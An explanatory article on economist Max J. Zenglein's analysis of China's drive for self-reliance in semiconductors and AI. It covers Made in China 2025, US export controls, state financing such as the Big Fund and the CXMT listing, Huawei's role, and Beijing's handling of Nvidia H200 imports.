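# Max J. Zenglein on China's drive for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI

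## Who is Max Zenglein, and what does he say Beijing wants?

Max J. Zenglein is an economist who studies China's industrial policy, or how the government steers money, companies and research towards industries it considers important. Since at least 2016 he has written mainly about one aim of that policy, technological self-reliance, mostly with co-authors. He and his colleagues use the term for Beijing's goal of making key technologies and building their supply chains at home, so that no other country can cut China off. Semiconductors (chips) are a weak point in that effort, and artificial intelligence, which runs on them, is one of the industries in which China most wants to lead.

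Zenglein studied in Buffalo, Berlin, Hong Kong and Kassel, and took his doctorate at Kassel in 2015. According to *Max J. Zenglein*, a profile by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), he worked as an economic analyst for the German Chamber of Commerce in Shenzhen and Beijing. The Conference Board, a research group whose members are mostly companies, notes in its own profile, *Max J. Zenglein*, that he was responsible for the Chamber's main reports on business confidence and the labour market. He then joined MERICS, a Berlin think tank that researches contemporary China, and became its chief economist. In July 2025 he moved to Singapore to lead The Conference Board's work on Asia's economy, strategy and finance.

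### The plans and the export controls

In May 2015 the Chinese government released Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy that named ten industries in which Chinese firms should become world leaders, including next-generation information technology, robots, aircraft, new energy vehicles and farm machinery. The strategy aimed to make China a major manufacturing power by 2025 and the leading one by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. That September an official advisory committee added a roadmap with targets for Chinese technology's market share at home and abroad, which alarmed countries whose companies stood to lose business. In December 2016 MERICS published a study of the strategy that Zenglein co-wrote with Jost Wübbeke, Mirjam Meissner, Jaqueline Ives and Björn Conrad. They drew on government documents and more than 60 interviews, and expected strong competition for Germany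 and the United States.

The United States then showed how vulnerable Chinese companies were to American export restrictions. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American parts and halted most of its business within weeks. Washington lifted the ban that July in return for a large fine and new management. In May 2019 it required suppliers to get a licence before selling American technology to Huawei, a much bigger company. A year later it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

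At the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2020, the yearly meeting at which China's leaders set economic priorities, Xi Jinping called for a "new type of whole-of-nation approach", in which government, companies and scientists would work together to close the country's technology gaps. The 14th Five-Year Plan, China's economic programme for 2021 to 2025, took the same approach. MERICS (2020) pointed out that it was the first five-year plan to make self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic pillar" of development. According to MERICS's *The National People's Congress + China as a global power + Economic reforms*, the draft plan named seven technology areas, including AI and semiconductors, and the government promised to raise research spending by more than seven percent a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly saw a new urgency in the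 plan about protecting China from foreign pressure, although earlier programmes had also called for home-grown innovation.

The next American measure distinguished between legacy and advanced chips. Engineers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number no longer measures any one part of the chip, but a lower number still means smaller transistors, so more fit on a chip and each uses less power. Legacy chips, defined here as 28 nanometres or above, are older designs used in cars, appliances and machines. Advanced chips are made with the newest processes, and smartphones and the data centres that train and run AI models need them.

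Advanced factories differ from legacy ones largely in their lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a coated silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A factory can draw finer lines with the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and ruins more chips. By 2022 only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, had brought EUV machines to market, and the Dutch government had not let it ship any to China. China therefore could not get a factory like the best ones in Taiwan or South Korea through spending alone.

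On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department built its export controls around this gap. It required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips, and it restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories that made such chips. The rules did not cover most legacy chips. Unlike the earlier measures against ZTE and Huawei, these controls applied to the whole country. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking tools.

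Beijing kept to the same course in the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which the government submitted to the national legislature in March 2026. The state news agency Xinhua called technological self-reliance a "strategic underpinning" in *China to accelerate tech self-reliance during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026), which is close to the wording of five years before. Zenglein had left MERICS by then, and MERICS published comments on the new plan by Rebecca Arcesati and Alexander Brown.

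### 2019: the name goes, the aim stays

Zenglein first set out his full thesis in July 2019, when many observers wondered whether Made in China 2025 was over. Chinese officials had been playing the strategy down since the summer of 2018. On instructions from Beijing, the media cut back their coverage, and drafters of policy papers largely dropped the strategy's name and the phrase "self-sufficiency rate". Xi did not mention the strategy in his remarks at the Central Economic Work Conference, nor did Premier Li Keqiang in his annual report to the legislature. Former finance minister Lou Jiwei publicly called it a waste of taxpayers' money.

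Zenglein and Holzmann (2019), in *Evolving Made in China 2025*, argued that dropping the name was a "tactical move". They wrote that foreign criticism had surprised Chinese leaders, who changed the language but kept the goals. As evidence, they pointed to the government's continued work on the strategy. By the end of 2018 the central government had issued 445 policy documents connected with it, and 28 of 31 provinces and municipalities had written their own plans. The government had announced about 90 percent of almost 4,000 pilot projects in the two years before the report, including the months when the name was disappearing. A revised roadmap also raised some of the market-share targets. Chinese firms were now to hold 90 percent of the home market for new energy vehicles by 2025.

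Only 48 of the 445 documents date from 2018, whereas three-quarters came out in 2016 and 2017. Zenglein and Holzmann explain the drop by saying that the government had finished designing the policy in early 2017 and had moved on to carrying it out, though it could also mean that the programme was winding down. The surge in pilot projects fits their explanation, but a count of projects is an imprecise measure because, as they observed, local governments often relabelled existing schemes to share in the money and prestige. Better evidence came later, when the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) wrote self-reliance into two successive five-year plans.

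Their other main claim was that dependence on foreign components was China's "Achilles heel". They drew Chinese technology as a house of cards. The top layer was applications such as facial recognition and autonomous driving, where China was strong. The middle layer was electric vehicle batteries, industrial robots and AI. The bottom layer, where China was weakest, was semiconductors, new materials and basic research. A Chinese company could thus be among the best in the world at facial recognition and still have to stop work if a foreign supplier withheld its chips. Something similar had just happened to ZTE. They also reprinted a list of technologies that the Commerce Department had proposed for export controls in November 2018, which already included AI chips. They warned that permanently losing access to such basics would be a serious setback for China. Washington tried to impose such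 a loss more than three years later.

Zenglein and Holzmann found that Chinese planners wanted to be ahead from the start in AI, electric vehicles and other young industries, where no foreign company had an entrenched lead. In older fields such as aircraft, machine tools and industrial software, they found planners content to be one or two generations behind, as long as there was a good enough Chinese supplier.

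The motive in this account was still mainly economic. Chinese wages had risen too far for the country to rely on cheap labour, but its companies could not yet match the productivity of those in rich countries, a position economists call the middle-income trap. China needed better technology to escape it. The party also needed growth because it offered the population prosperity in return for accepting its tight hold on power.

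### 2021 to 2023: security moves ahead of growth

On 19 October 2021, Zenglein and two MERICS colleagues published *Course Correction* (Brown, Gunter and Zenglein, 2021). The study interpreted the 14th Five-Year Plan as part of the strategy Xi had called "dual circulation" in April 2020. Domestic demand and innovation were to drive the economy, while trade was to supplement them and bring in technology that China lacked. The trade war, they wrote, had sent the self-reliance campaign "into overdrive". China still had far to go, as its trade deficit in semiconductors had grown from about 192 billion dollars in 2017 to about 233 billion in 2020.

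They wrote that self-reliance did not mean a return to the isolation of the Mao years. Beijing would develop technology at home where it could, persuade foreign producers to move their operations to China where it had to, and import where there was no alternative. They called this "hedged integration" and considered it a long-standing party practice, now pursued on terms that suited China better. They also found disagreement among senior figures. Yu Yongding, a former central bank adviser, wanted a relatively complete industrial system within China, while Vice Premier Liu He saw the same strategy as a chance for market reforms.

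Two years later the argument had hardened. Zenglein and Gunter (2023), in *The Party Knows Best*, maintained that Xi had replaced an economic policy built around development with one built around geopolitics. They ranked his priorities up to 2049:

1. Self-reliance in technology and supply chains, so that no other country can hold China down by denying it resources, technology, capital or markets.
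2. A wider spread of foreign economic ties, with more suppliers for what China cannot produce itself, such as oil, soybeans and iron ore, and new markets for its exports.
3. The maintenance and strengthening of the social and economic base at home. Growth belongs here. It "still matters", but it is no longer the top priority.

Zenglein and Gunter attributed the change in order mostly to events. Self-reliance is an old communist principle, but before 2018 few private companies or scientists in China cared about it, because they could buy what they needed abroad and it was usually better. The measures against ZTE and Huawei gave them a reason to care. Then, for two years during the pandemic, China looked safer and more orderly than the rest of the world, which allowed Xi to treat growth as a less important measure of success. They also pointed to a change in the party's basic line, from economic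 development to "coordinating development and security".

That official formula names both goals without ranking them, so the ranking has to be inferred from how the party-state behaves. The best evidence for it is that Beijing is willing to have companies spend heavily to develop technology they could have imported. A government that cared most about growth would have little reason to want this. When Chinese officials softened their language in 2023 and courted foreign investors again, some saw a return to pragmatism, but Zenglein and Gunter attributed the change to "tone and timing" because the rules that had tightened the party's control between 2020 and 2022 remained in force.

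They did not blame all of this on Xi. Each Chinese step towards self-reliance gives the United States and its allies another reason to restrict technology, and each restriction makes self-reliance look wiser to Beijing. Both sides would gain from returning to open trade. But if China gave up its campaign, it might find itself cut off anyway and too far behind to catch up, and if the United States and its allies reopened their markets, China might use the access to replace them. Because each side fears the worst outcome more than it values the best one, neither has much reason to move first. On this reasoning, the export controls of 2022 could slow China down but were unlikely to make it abandon its goal.

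Zenglein has also made the central point under his own name. In MERICS's *What to expect from the German chancellor's upcoming trip to China*, he listed technological "autocracy" (presumably a slip for autarky) and control over the economy as Xi's continuing priorities, and advised readers to judge Chinese promises of openness against those priorities.

### 2025: from ten industries to all of them

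In June 2025, a month before Zenglein started at The Conference Board, MERICS published *Beyond Made in China 2025*, a comment by him and Alexander Brown. Its subtitle, "China's dream of broad-based industrial greatness", describes an ambition much wider than a list of ten industries. The wider ambition follows from putting security first, because a country that fears being cut off has to worry about any part it cannot make, however ordinary, and not just the industries it wants to lead.

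Andreas Mischer, another MERICS analyst, also wrote in 2025 that Beijing had widened its goals. But he described technological self-reliance as a new priority in *Made in China 2025* that fully emerged only after the launch in 2015. Zenglein and Holzmann had seen independence from foreign technology as part of the strategy from the beginning, and the market-share targets of September 2015 support their view. The two accounts are compatible if Beijing already wanted self-reliance in 2015 and came to see it as urgent after ZTE.

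Zenglein has kept working on the subject since his move. In April 2026 he published a discussion paper, *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, with Robin Schindowski of KU Leuven and Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS. They argue that academic research has neglected the conceptual foundations of China's industrial policy, and they systematically review Chinese-language sources to build a general framework for analysing that policy.

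## How does Beijing steer money and companies into chips and AI?

Private companies develop much of China's new technology, so the party-state cannot achieve self-reliance just by giving orders to the firms it owns. Zenglein and Gunter argued that Xi cares less about who owns a company than about what it contributes to national goals. They sorted the ways the party-state influences companies into three groups: ownership and governance, "sticks", and "carrots".

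Ownership and governance tools give officials a say in a company's decisions. Besides running companies outright, the state can take a golden share, a tiny stake with special voting rights. State bodies took golden shares of 1 percent in two subsidiaries of the e-commerce company Alibaba, according to Gunter's case study of the company in the same report.

Beijing penalizes companies that put their money and talent in what it considers the wrong place. In November 2020 it blocked Ant, Alibaba's financial arm, from going public in what would have been the largest stock market flotation in history. Days later, regulators published draft antitrust rules for internet platforms. Alibaba, which had until then mostly limited its chip research to design, began to invest in other parts of the semiconductor supply chain. Gunter concluded that Beijing had intimidated the company into serving the state's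 goals. Alibaba probably also invested because its large cloud business needs chips and could lose access to American ones.

Beijing's incentives include subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans, help with research, guaranteed customers and protection from foreign competitors. It at first gave makers of electric cars huge amounts of aid with little direction. Once some could survive commercially, Beijing tightened its standards and cut the aid, and the weakest companies left the market.

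Beijing assigns some companies to a "national team", a group charged with closing a particular technology gap. Zenglein and Gunter list this among the sticks, but Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, found that membership brings advantages at home. The drawback is the risk of American sanctions, which leads companies to avoid publicising their role.

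These policies do not make China a command economy. Zenglein and Gunter stressed that most private firms work in fields Beijing does not consider strategic, where the party-state leaves them much more room. Private companies' share of fixed investment fell by about ten percentage points in Xi's first decade, but mainly because services and real estate slowed. Private investment in manufacturing grew quickly.

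### The innovation chain

The party-state applies these tools along what Zenglein and Gunter call the innovation chain, the path from basic research to a product on sale. Ministries draw up roadmaps that set timetables and assign responsibilities. Universities and state institutes do the early research. Beijing expects large companies to support them and to invest in start-ups. It then helps promising start-ups find capital and customers.

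Alexander Brown's case study, also in the 2023 report, follows Leaderdrive along this path. The company makes harmonic reducers, a core robot component that Chinese manufacturers used to import from Japan. In 2017 it began leading a national research project with 13.4 million yuan of central government money, and it built long-term partnerships with several universities. In 2019 it entered the first batch of Little Giants, small and medium-sized high-tech firms that the government selects for special support. In 2020 it listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and raised 1.06 billion yuan. Some of China's largest robot makers became key customers, and by 2021 it held a quarter of the domestic market for harmonic reducers.

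Leaderdrive received 78 million yuan in subsidies between 2019 and 2022, less than a thirteenth of what it raised in the flotation. The Little Giant label may help a company like this more by attracting investors and customers than by qualifying it for subsidies. Brown presents Leaderdrive as a success for party guidance, but the government selects firms that are already doing well, so it is hard to know how much the support contributed to the company's later growth.

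The chain is weakest at its first stage, basic research. Schindowski and colleagues, in the April 2026 paper that Zenglein co-wrote, report that basic research made up 6 to 7 percent of China's research spending in 2024, while shares above 20 percent are common in developed countries. Universities and industry also worked largely apart. Officials now try to connect them through innovation consortia, which are alliances of companies, universities and institutes formed to solve a particular technical problem. In an "open competition", a government agency publishes the problem and picks one team to solve it. In a "horse race", several teams work on the problem at once and the agency chooses one or two winners at the end, which takes more effort but reduces the risk of backing the wrong team.

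### First make it work, then make it competitive

Zenglein and Gunter divide catching up into two stages. Chinese companies reach tech effectiveness when they can make a product that does the job, even if it is expensive or slightly out of date. They reach market efficiency when they can make it at a competitive cost. The first stage is often enough for Beijing's immediate purposes. An electric car with a range of 200 kilometres suits most commuters about as well as one with 300, and a phone with a 22-nanometre chip can do much of what a phone with a 14-nanometre chip can.

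Beijing's policy depends on how far Chinese companies have got:

- It tries to close gaps in as many strategic technologies as possible.
- Once a Chinese product works, it protects the home market so that the makers can sell enough to become efficient.
- Where China is far behind, it falls back on the "hedged integration" of the 2021 study, while Chinese companies work on replacements.

High-speed rail went through all of this. China wanted a network but could not build the trains, so it let in Kawasaki, Alstom, Siemens and Bombardier on condition that they form joint ventures and transfer technology to two Chinese manufacturers, CNR and CSR. These later merged into CRRC, which learned to build trains as good as the foreign ones. State purchasers then favoured CRRC and pushed its competitors out of all but a few niches. CRRC's home market was the largest high-speed network in the world, which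 gave it the orders it needed to become efficient.

The same kind of protection now covers digital technology. Operators of "critical information infrastructure" may buy equipment only from suppliers that several government bodies have approved, and foreign suppliers complain that they face much closer scrutiny than Chinese ones. A broader campaign for "autonomous and controllable" technology encourages other industries to build supply chains that could work without foreign suppliers.

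Beijing can be very welcoming to foreign companies in fields where China is behind. In 2018 it allowed BASF and ExxonMobil to plan chemical plants worth about $10 billion each without a Chinese partner, which it had never done before. The plants would make advanced chemicals that Chinese customers had previously imported. Zenglein and Gunter thought TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, or ASML could "effectively name their price" if they moved their most advanced production to China.

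In rail, Beijing traded Chinese orders for foreign technology. It cannot do the same in chips because export controls forbid foreign companies from handing over the technology, and the strategy had failed in chips even before the controls. Schindowski and colleagues argue that foreign train makers wanted Chinese orders, while foreign chip companies mainly manufactured in China and sold the chips elsewhere, so Beijing had little to bargain with. The government has therefore had to rely much more on money.

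### Who pays for the chips?

The best-known source of money is the Big Fund, formally the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which the central government set up in 2014. It buys stakes in chip companies instead of giving them grants. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an overview that the think tank updates regularly, puts the fund's investment at more than 686 billion yuan (87.5 billion euros). That matches the capital raised in the fund's three phases, so some of it may still be unspent. (The timeline on the same page misprints the second and third phases as ten times their real size.)

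| Phase | Start | Capital | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | about 138 billion yuan | Chip factories, memory chips |
| Second | 2019 | about 204 billion yuan | Chip factories, memory chips, materials, design start-ups |
| Third | 2024 | about 344 billion yuan | AI chips and advanced equipment (expected) |

Schindowski and colleagues found that in its first phase the fund mostly backed established manufacturers such as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. It put about 19 percent of its investment into Yangtze Memory (YMTC), which it founded in 2016 with Hubei province and the state-owned Tsinghua Unigroup. Two leading makers of chipmaking equipment, AMEC and Naura, together received only about 2 percent, so the fund spent very little on the machines that the United States would restrict in 2022. The second phase spread the money more widely. In an earlier version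 of *Semiconductors*, MERICS analysts expected the third phase to concentrate on the gaps that the US controls had exposed.

The fund also lost money to corruption and poor investments. Tsinghua Unigroup, which had coordinated much of the first phase, defaulted on its bonds and entered bankruptcy reorganisation in 2021. In May 2025 a court convicted its former chief executive, Zhao Weiguo, of corruption and gave him what amounts to a life sentence. Prosecutors also charged senior managers of the Big Fund. But YMTC became one of the first phase's successes.

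Local governments have supplied much of the rest through their own investment funds, and chip companies also receive tax breaks. Nobody knows the total. Zenglein and Holzmann cited a report that China had more than 1,800 government industrial funds in March 2018, with a combined size of about three trillion yuan across all industries. They warned against taking such numbers at face value, because local officials overstate what they have collected to look loyal to Beijing, and spending often falls far short of pledges.

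Many local governments are now short of money, while the goals have become more ambitious, so chipmakers have turned to the stock market. The government had prepared for this by opening boards for young technology companies in Shenzhen in 2009 and Shanghai in 2019, and a new exchange in Beijing in 2021. Little Giants made up 40 percent of all new listings on the three exchanges in 2022.

The largest chip flotation so far is by CXMT, a memory-chip maker from the eastern city of Hefei, whose shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. MERICS reports that it raised 66.6 billion yuan (9.8 billion dollars). According to Deloitte, which assisted with the listing, that sum includes extra shares that CXMT could issue under an over-allotment option, and the basic offering raised 57.9 billion yuan. Even the smaller amount was nearly twice what CXMT had earmarked for its investment projects (Liu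 2026, *China’s CXMT valued at US$85 billion in record Shanghai IPO*). The share price rose more than fivefold on the first day, making CXMT the most valuable company on any mainland exchange.

The Hefei city government gained the most from the flotation. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026) estimated its paper profit at 1.16 trillion yuan, well above the combined capital of all three phases of the Big Fund. Hefei could not sell its stake without driving the price down, but its example will encourage other cities to bet on chips. Private savings can relieve the state budget, but they are limited too. Caixin also reported that the flotation drew money out of other shares and set off a sell-off in semiconductor stocks.

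The state still has influence under this arrangement. Hefei's government remains CXMT's largest shareholder group, and regulators still decide which companies may list. CXMT was the first to benefit from a "pre-review" scheme for technology companies that regulators introduced in June 2025. But the new money now comes from investors, who are more fickle than ministries. CXMT floated during a global shortage of memory chips, when AI had pushed its quarterly revenue up more than 700 percent in a year, according to Chan (2026), in *A Chinese chip maker’s shares surged 466% in their first day*. Its rivals may find investors harder to please if memory prices fall. The next in line is YMTC, whose application for a listing worth 33 billion yuan was accepted by the Shanghai exchange in August 2026, according to TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026).

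### How the state backed Huawei

Huawei shows the range of Beijing's support better than any other company. In the 2023 report, which includes Brown's case study of Huawei, Zenglein and Gunter remark that Beijing didn't need to pressure the company because it already shared the government's aims.

State support for Huawei began long before the American sanctions. Foreign telecoms companies had to share intellectual property in return for access to the Chinese market, which helped Huawei in its early years. The government then gave Huawei priority in contracts for network equipment at home. Hmaidi adds that in the 4G era, the government licensed only a Chinese-backed version of the standard, which European suppliers did not offer. State banks lent tens of billions of dollars to Huawei and its customers abroad. Brown cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of 46 billion dollars in loans, credit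 lines and other help from state lenders, and up to 25 billion in tax savings between 2008 and 2018. Only part of this help was a gift, since Huawei has to repay loans and may never draw on a credit line. Direct subsidies were much smaller, at about 950 million dollars in 2022, though they had more than doubled within a year.

Beijing also helped Huawei survive after Washington restricted its access to American technology. The state arranged for a separate owner to take over Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, so that the sanctions would no longer apply to Honor. Chinese officials threatened several countries with retaliation if they shut Huawei out of their networks.

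Beijing also steers other companies through Huawei. Huawei launched an investment firm, Hubble, in 2019, and it had backed more than 80 Chinese semiconductor companies by the time Brown wrote. Hmaidi cites reports that the central and Shenzhen governments had given Huawei 215 billion yuan since 2021 to build chip factories or help others build them. If that is right, Huawei received more than the Big Fund raised in its second phase.

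Schindowski and colleagues think the leadership deliberately shifted from the Big Fund to Huawei after the corruption scandals and the export controls of 2022. They compare the arrangement to China's "chain leader" system, in which a senior official gathers resources for an industry and a leading company, the "chain owner", organises the suppliers. In chips, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and a team at the state planning agency identify the gaps, while Huawei brings companies and research institutes together to close them. One group is trying to build an EUV machine. They concede that evidence for the period since 2022 is limited, and their list of the group's members is based on what another analyst called an educated guess.

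Giving Huawei this much power disadvantages other companies. SMIC, for example, has to reserve some of its advanced capacity for Huawei's smartphone chips, and its managers are reportedly uneasy about Huawei's growing role. A fund that invests in both companies has less reason to favour one of them than Huawei does, because Huawei, as a chain owner, needs chips for its own phones.

### New industries, old industries and AI

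In their April 2026 paper, Schindowski and colleagues found that Chinese planners sort industries into three types, which explains why Beijing spreads its support so widely. Future industries, such as quantum computing and humanoid robots, still need scientific breakthroughs before they have much to sell. Emerging industries, such as electric vehicles and new materials, have products but are still growing. Traditional industries, such as textiles, are large and established.

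The paper's main argument is that Beijing concentrates its support on the links between these types. When a science project yields a product that can sell, a future industry becomes an emerging one. Many emerging industries make equipment or materials that only other companies buy, and traditional industries can be those customers. A textile mill that installs automated looms becomes more productive, and its order helps the loom maker grow and improve. Experience gained in emerging industries also informs research on future ones.

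In the 2000s, many Chinese officials wanted to clear out low-end manufacturing to make room for high technology. The industry ministry, founded in 2008, argued instead that new industries depend on the skills and demand of old ones, and Made in China 2025 adopted this view. The paper does not test whether the policy works, but its textile case suggests that it can be slow. By 2020, almost all large Chinese textile firms had a certificate for greener production, but only a handful had qualified for the scheme that rewards automated factories.

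The authors also argue that the state increasingly matches suppliers with buyers, and companies with laboratories, so studies that count only subsidies and cheap loans will underestimate its role. This adds to the 2023 report, which focused more on how the party disciplines companies.

In this system, AI is both an industry and a tool for other industries. Zenglein treats it as one of several strategic industries, while Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi write the detailed analysis of Chinese AI at MERICS. In the 2023 report, Zenglein and Gunter listed AI among the fields to which Xi wanted to direct the country's resources. Xi had also called for "assassin's mace" technologies, a Chinese expression for a trump card, in an April 2020 speech. Zenglein and Gunter suggested AI, quantum computing, life sciences and new materials as candidates. If other countries came to depend on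 China for such a technology, Washington would be more reluctant to cut off China's chip supply.

China can't easily use AI to deter the United States as long as the best AI chips come from abroad, because the United States can slow China's AI development. Minerals offered stronger leverage in 2023. That July, Beijing announced export controls on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. China produced 97 percent of the world's gallium at the time.

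The 15th Five-Year Plan gives AI a larger role than the 14th, which listed it among seven technology areas. In its October 2025 proposals for the new plan, the party's Central Committee called for an "AI Plus" programme to bring AI into industry, scientific research, public services and government. The programme would apply the logic of the April 2026 paper to AI by creating demand for it across the rest of the economy.

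Wider use of AI also raises demand for chips, which local governments have tried to direct to Chinese suppliers. In 2025 the city of Beijing offered subsidies to companies that bought domestically made AI processors. Huawei leads that market, and the government named it a national champion for AI infrastructure and software in 2019. Alibaba and Tencent, two of the biggest Chinese cloud and AI companies, reportedly have the task of developing RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor follows. Hmaidi explains that anyone may use RISC-V, whereas the two main alternatives, x86 and ARM, fall under American export controls. When she wrote in 2024, RISC-V was not yet mature enough for AI, and Chinese companies still preferred ARM where they could get it.

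## How far has the drive succeeded, and at what cost?

In 2025, the last year of Made in China 2025, several organisations checked whether the strategy had worked. Zenglein told the *Financial Times* that comparing results with the official targets missed the strategy's whole goal, which was "to become a manufacturing superpower". (CFO India reprinted the article, by Joe Leahy, Nian Liu and Ryan McMorrow, as *The lessons from China's dominance in manufacturing* (2025).) Zenglein had said much the same in January to Brooks and Fang (2025), in *Made in China 2025 'hugely successful' despite US efforts to thwart plan*.

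### Targets or power?

The most detailed comparison with the targets came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance* (2025), it checked the main targets in the 2015 roadmap, which had more than 250. China had broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors, including electric vehicles, ships, and medicines and medical devices. It missed all three of the targets that the commission checked for chips:

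| Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers hold 50 percent of the home chip market | 16.6 percent in 2020 |
| Chinese suppliers hold 50 percent of the home market for chipmaking equipment | 16 percent in the third quarter of 2024 |
| China holds more than 14 percent of the global chip market | 11 percent of global value added in 2022 |

The research firm Rhodium Group scored the ten industries on outcomes instead of targets in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a 2025 study for the US Chamber of Commerce. It assessed whether China had become less dependent on imports and on foreign companies, and whether Chinese companies were globally competitive and led in technology. Only rail and power equipment did well on all four measures.

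The two studies disagree in ways that support Zenglein's objection. The commission does not count rail as a success because China missed its export goals, though it calls China a global leader in the industry. It does count medicines and medical devices as successes, but Rhodium rated them weak or mixed, and Mischer points out that China still relies on foreign suppliers for the most advanced products. The chip targets may also have been unrealistic from the start. Dan Kim and John VerWey, analysts whom the commission quotes, thought the targets required "highly questionable assumptions".

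China could hardly fail Zenglein's own standard, because it was already the world's largest manufacturer in 2015. Most of the rise in its share of global manufacturing value added came before the strategy began. According to Rhodium Group, that share rose from 14 percent in 2008 to 26 percent in 2015. Jens Eskelund, president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, said it was "mission accomplished" if the goal was to lead the world in manufacturing, and put China's share at 29 percent in 2025.

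In 2015, Beijing considered Chinese manufacturing "large but not strong", and it wanted strength as well as size. Neither article quotes Zenglein on how to measure strength, but his 2019 study with Holzmann suggests a test. If dependence on foreign components is China's Achilles heel, a strong manufacturer should be able to keep working when a foreign supplier cuts it off. China could fail that test, and it still does in advanced chips.

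### Chips

In August 2023, after the American export controls of October 2022, Huawei began selling a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Many people in Washington had not expected this, because SMIC had no EUV machines and had to use repeated exposures with older ones.

The chip was a clear case of what Zenglein and Gunter call tech effectiveness, because it was good enough for an expensive phone. But TSMC had made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei in 2018 and a 5-nanometre one in 2020, before American rules ended the arrangement. SMIC was therefore about five years behind TSMC, and Huawei's new phone had a less advanced chip than the one it sold three years earlier. TSMC has since moved on to 2 nanometres. The commission reports that many analysts consider China "at least two years" behind the cutting edge, which looks generous to China.

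SMIC has done better in sales. In early 2024 it became the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, although it had only 6 percent of global revenue. Much of China's growth has been in legacy chips.

Chinese toolmakers are further behind than SMIC. According to the commission, in 2023 they met only 9.6 percent of domestic demand for equipment to make chips at 20 to 14 nanometres. Mischer wrote that China still could not master EUV lithography as of August 2025. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The machine also has to focus the light with extremely precise mirrors, because glass absorbs EUV light, and these mirrors are very hard to make.

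China has come closer to the leaders in memory. CXMT makes DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. According to its prospectus, it had about 4 percent of worldwide DRAM sales in the second quarter of 2025, which made it fourth, behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. CXMT's revenue has since risen enormously, but its share will have grown much less, because a steep rise in memory prices has increased its rivals' sales too.

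Prices also distort the trade figures. China exported chips worth 256.75 billion dollars in the first eight months of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Ma's *China's semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (2026). Exports in October alone were up 137.1 percent, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Ma that the growth came mainly from the development of China's own chip industry. In Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026), Wang Qing, an analyst at a Chinese credit-rating company, instead attributed it to the AI boom, which had pushed up chip prices.

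Wang's explanation is more convincing. *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026) reports that the average exported chip was worth about a dollar in the first half of the year. Most of these chips therefore cannot have been anything like an AI processor. Samsung and SK Hynix also make memory chips in China, and exports from those plants count as Chinese. Rhodium Group lists memory among the industries in which China reduced its imports by getting foreign companies to produce locally.

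Imports have grown too. They rose 52 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Партнер России нарастил импорт чипов на 52 процента* (2026), which cites Chinese customs data. In 2024 China imported about 386 billion dollars' worth of chips and exported about 160 billion. At those levels, a 52 percent rise in imports adds more dollars than a doubling of exports, so the chip trade deficit has probably not shrunk. It was about 226 billion dollars in 2024, almost the same as the 233 billion of 2020. The deficit somewhat overstates China's dependence, because Chinese factories put many of the imported chips into phones and computers for export.

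### Does China import where it must?

Zenglein and Gunter expected China to go on importing foreign technology "where it has no other choice", and gave the most advanced chips as the main example. For a long time nobody could test this prediction on the best AI chips, because the United States would not sell them. Then it offered to sell the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor for training and running AI models.

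President Trump announced the change after meeting Xi in 2025, and in January 2026 his administration began reviewing export applications case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and collected a 25 percent tariff by routing the chips through the United States. But in July a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

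Around the same time, Beijing relented a little. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. By August it was letting in some H200s case by case. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

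Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

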